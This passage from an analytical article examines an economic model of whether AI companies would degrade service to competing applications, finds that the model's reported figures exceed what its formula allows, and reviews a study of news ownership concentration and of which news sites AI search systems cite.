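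Besanson applies the model to four companies and concludes that Google and OpenAI have the most to gain from discriminating. For Anthropic's consumer chatbot the predicted gap is close to zero, because Anthropic earned about 80 per cent of its revenue from business customers and from selling access to its models. Its coding business is riskier, since Claude Code competes with tools that run on Claude.

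These figures are weak evidence. Besanson chose several inputs by judgement, including how hard it is for customers to switch, and stresses that the results are not estimates. The model has only one supplier, but in practice customers can choose among at least three large ones. The figures for harm to users, $35 billion to $95 billion a year, depend on an assumed loss of $8 to $25 per user.

Besanson's reported gaps for Google and OpenAI are also larger than the formula allows. For Google, Besanson sets *a* at 0.8 and *m* at 0.4. The part of the formula that depends on market shares is at most 0.5, when the company and a single competitor each have half the market. The gap therefore cannot exceed 0.16 (0.8 × 0.4 × 0.5), even if Google loses no access revenue, yet Besanson reports 0.27. For OpenAI, the maximum is about 0.19 and the reported gap is 0.20. The general reasoning about incentives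 is sound, but the figures for each company do not follow from it.

The model also does not settle whether separation would be better than neutrality rules. Besanson prefers the rules because separation would eliminate the savings from running an AI model and an application together, but the calculations for the four companies set those savings to zero.

### Looking for a measured case

No measurements appear to show that an AI company has degraded a competitor's service. As of April 2026, Besanson knew of no systematic public data on differences in service and no public evidence that Anthropic favored Claude Code over other coding tools. Shortly before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 that month, developers complained that the previous version had become worse, and some suspected that Anthropic had moved computing power to other projects. Anthropic denied doing so deliberately. A shortage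 of capacity or a change in users' requests could also explain the complaints.

The closest documented examples are Windsurf, where the motive is disputed, and the start-up that waited for chips behind a cloud company's larger partner. In both cases, a supplier put a smaller customer at a disadvantage, but no one has measured how much this hurt the customer or whether the supplier's own products gained.

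Besanson describes a test for hidden discrimination in which a researcher sends the same requests through a company's own application and through its API at the same time of day, and repeats this for months. The test would need to match region, price tier and volume of use. Even then, a difference might be innocent, because a company's own application often adds search, stored answers or special instructions. An outsider could probably detect a large and lasting difference in speed, but not tell whether it was deliberate.

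The lack of a measured case is only a weak reason to wait. In cable, economists could estimate the effects of withholding sports channels only because everyone knew which distributors carried them. But nobody publishes how fast a model serves each customer, so discrimination could be common without showing up in public data.

### AI search and the ownership of news

AI may also concentrate an industry that AI companies do not own. Carragher and Carley (2026), in *Who Owns Digital News, and Who Gets Cited*, identified the owners and traffic of 9,761 news websites. They then calculated concentration in 77 countries using the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the measure used earlier for Japanese stations.

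Their results offer some support for the idea behind ownership caps. In the 55 countries with suitable surveys, journalists tended to report more pressure from owners where traffic was concentrated among fewer owners. The correlation was 0.32, where 1 is a perfect match, and it held after the researchers controlled for income, population and internet access. But countries differ in many other ways, and a correlation of this size leaves most of the variation unexplained.

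Carragher and Carley also counted how often five AI systems cited each news site. In most countries, citations were more concentrated than traffic. When they grouped sites by owner, which they could do in at most 54 countries, citations ranged from 1.1 times as concentrated as traffic for Grok to 1.8 times for Gemini.

They then compared this with a large merger. In October 2026 Paramount Skydance, which owns CBS, bought Warner Bros. Discovery, which owns CNN, for more than $110 billion. By their measure, the deal raised the concentration of American online news by 9.9 per cent. Concentration would rise by 33.3 per cent if every search that now sends readers to news sites instead went through Google's AI Overviews, the summaries at the top of its results, and readers followed the citations.

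The comparison is between an actual merger and a hypothetical extreme case. People click on only about one in twenty of the links that AI systems cite, so traffic may not follow citations. An AI answer also has room for only a few sources, so some concentration is unavoidable. The citation counts are skewed towards English and American questions, and the researchers could identify the owners of only 29 per cent of the news sites, though these sites received 70 per cent of the traffic. Carragher and Carley present the AI results as hypotheses for later studies to test.

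Even so, neither the old television cap nor a ban on owning news outlets would apply here, because Google could change which news companies people read without buying any of them. A cap on each AI system's share of users might help if different systems cited different sources, but the systems' rankings of news sites matched one another more closely (a typical correlation of 0.65) than they matched the sites' actual traffic (0.51). Spreading readers across five AI systems would therefore give them a wider range of news than one system does, but not five times as wide.
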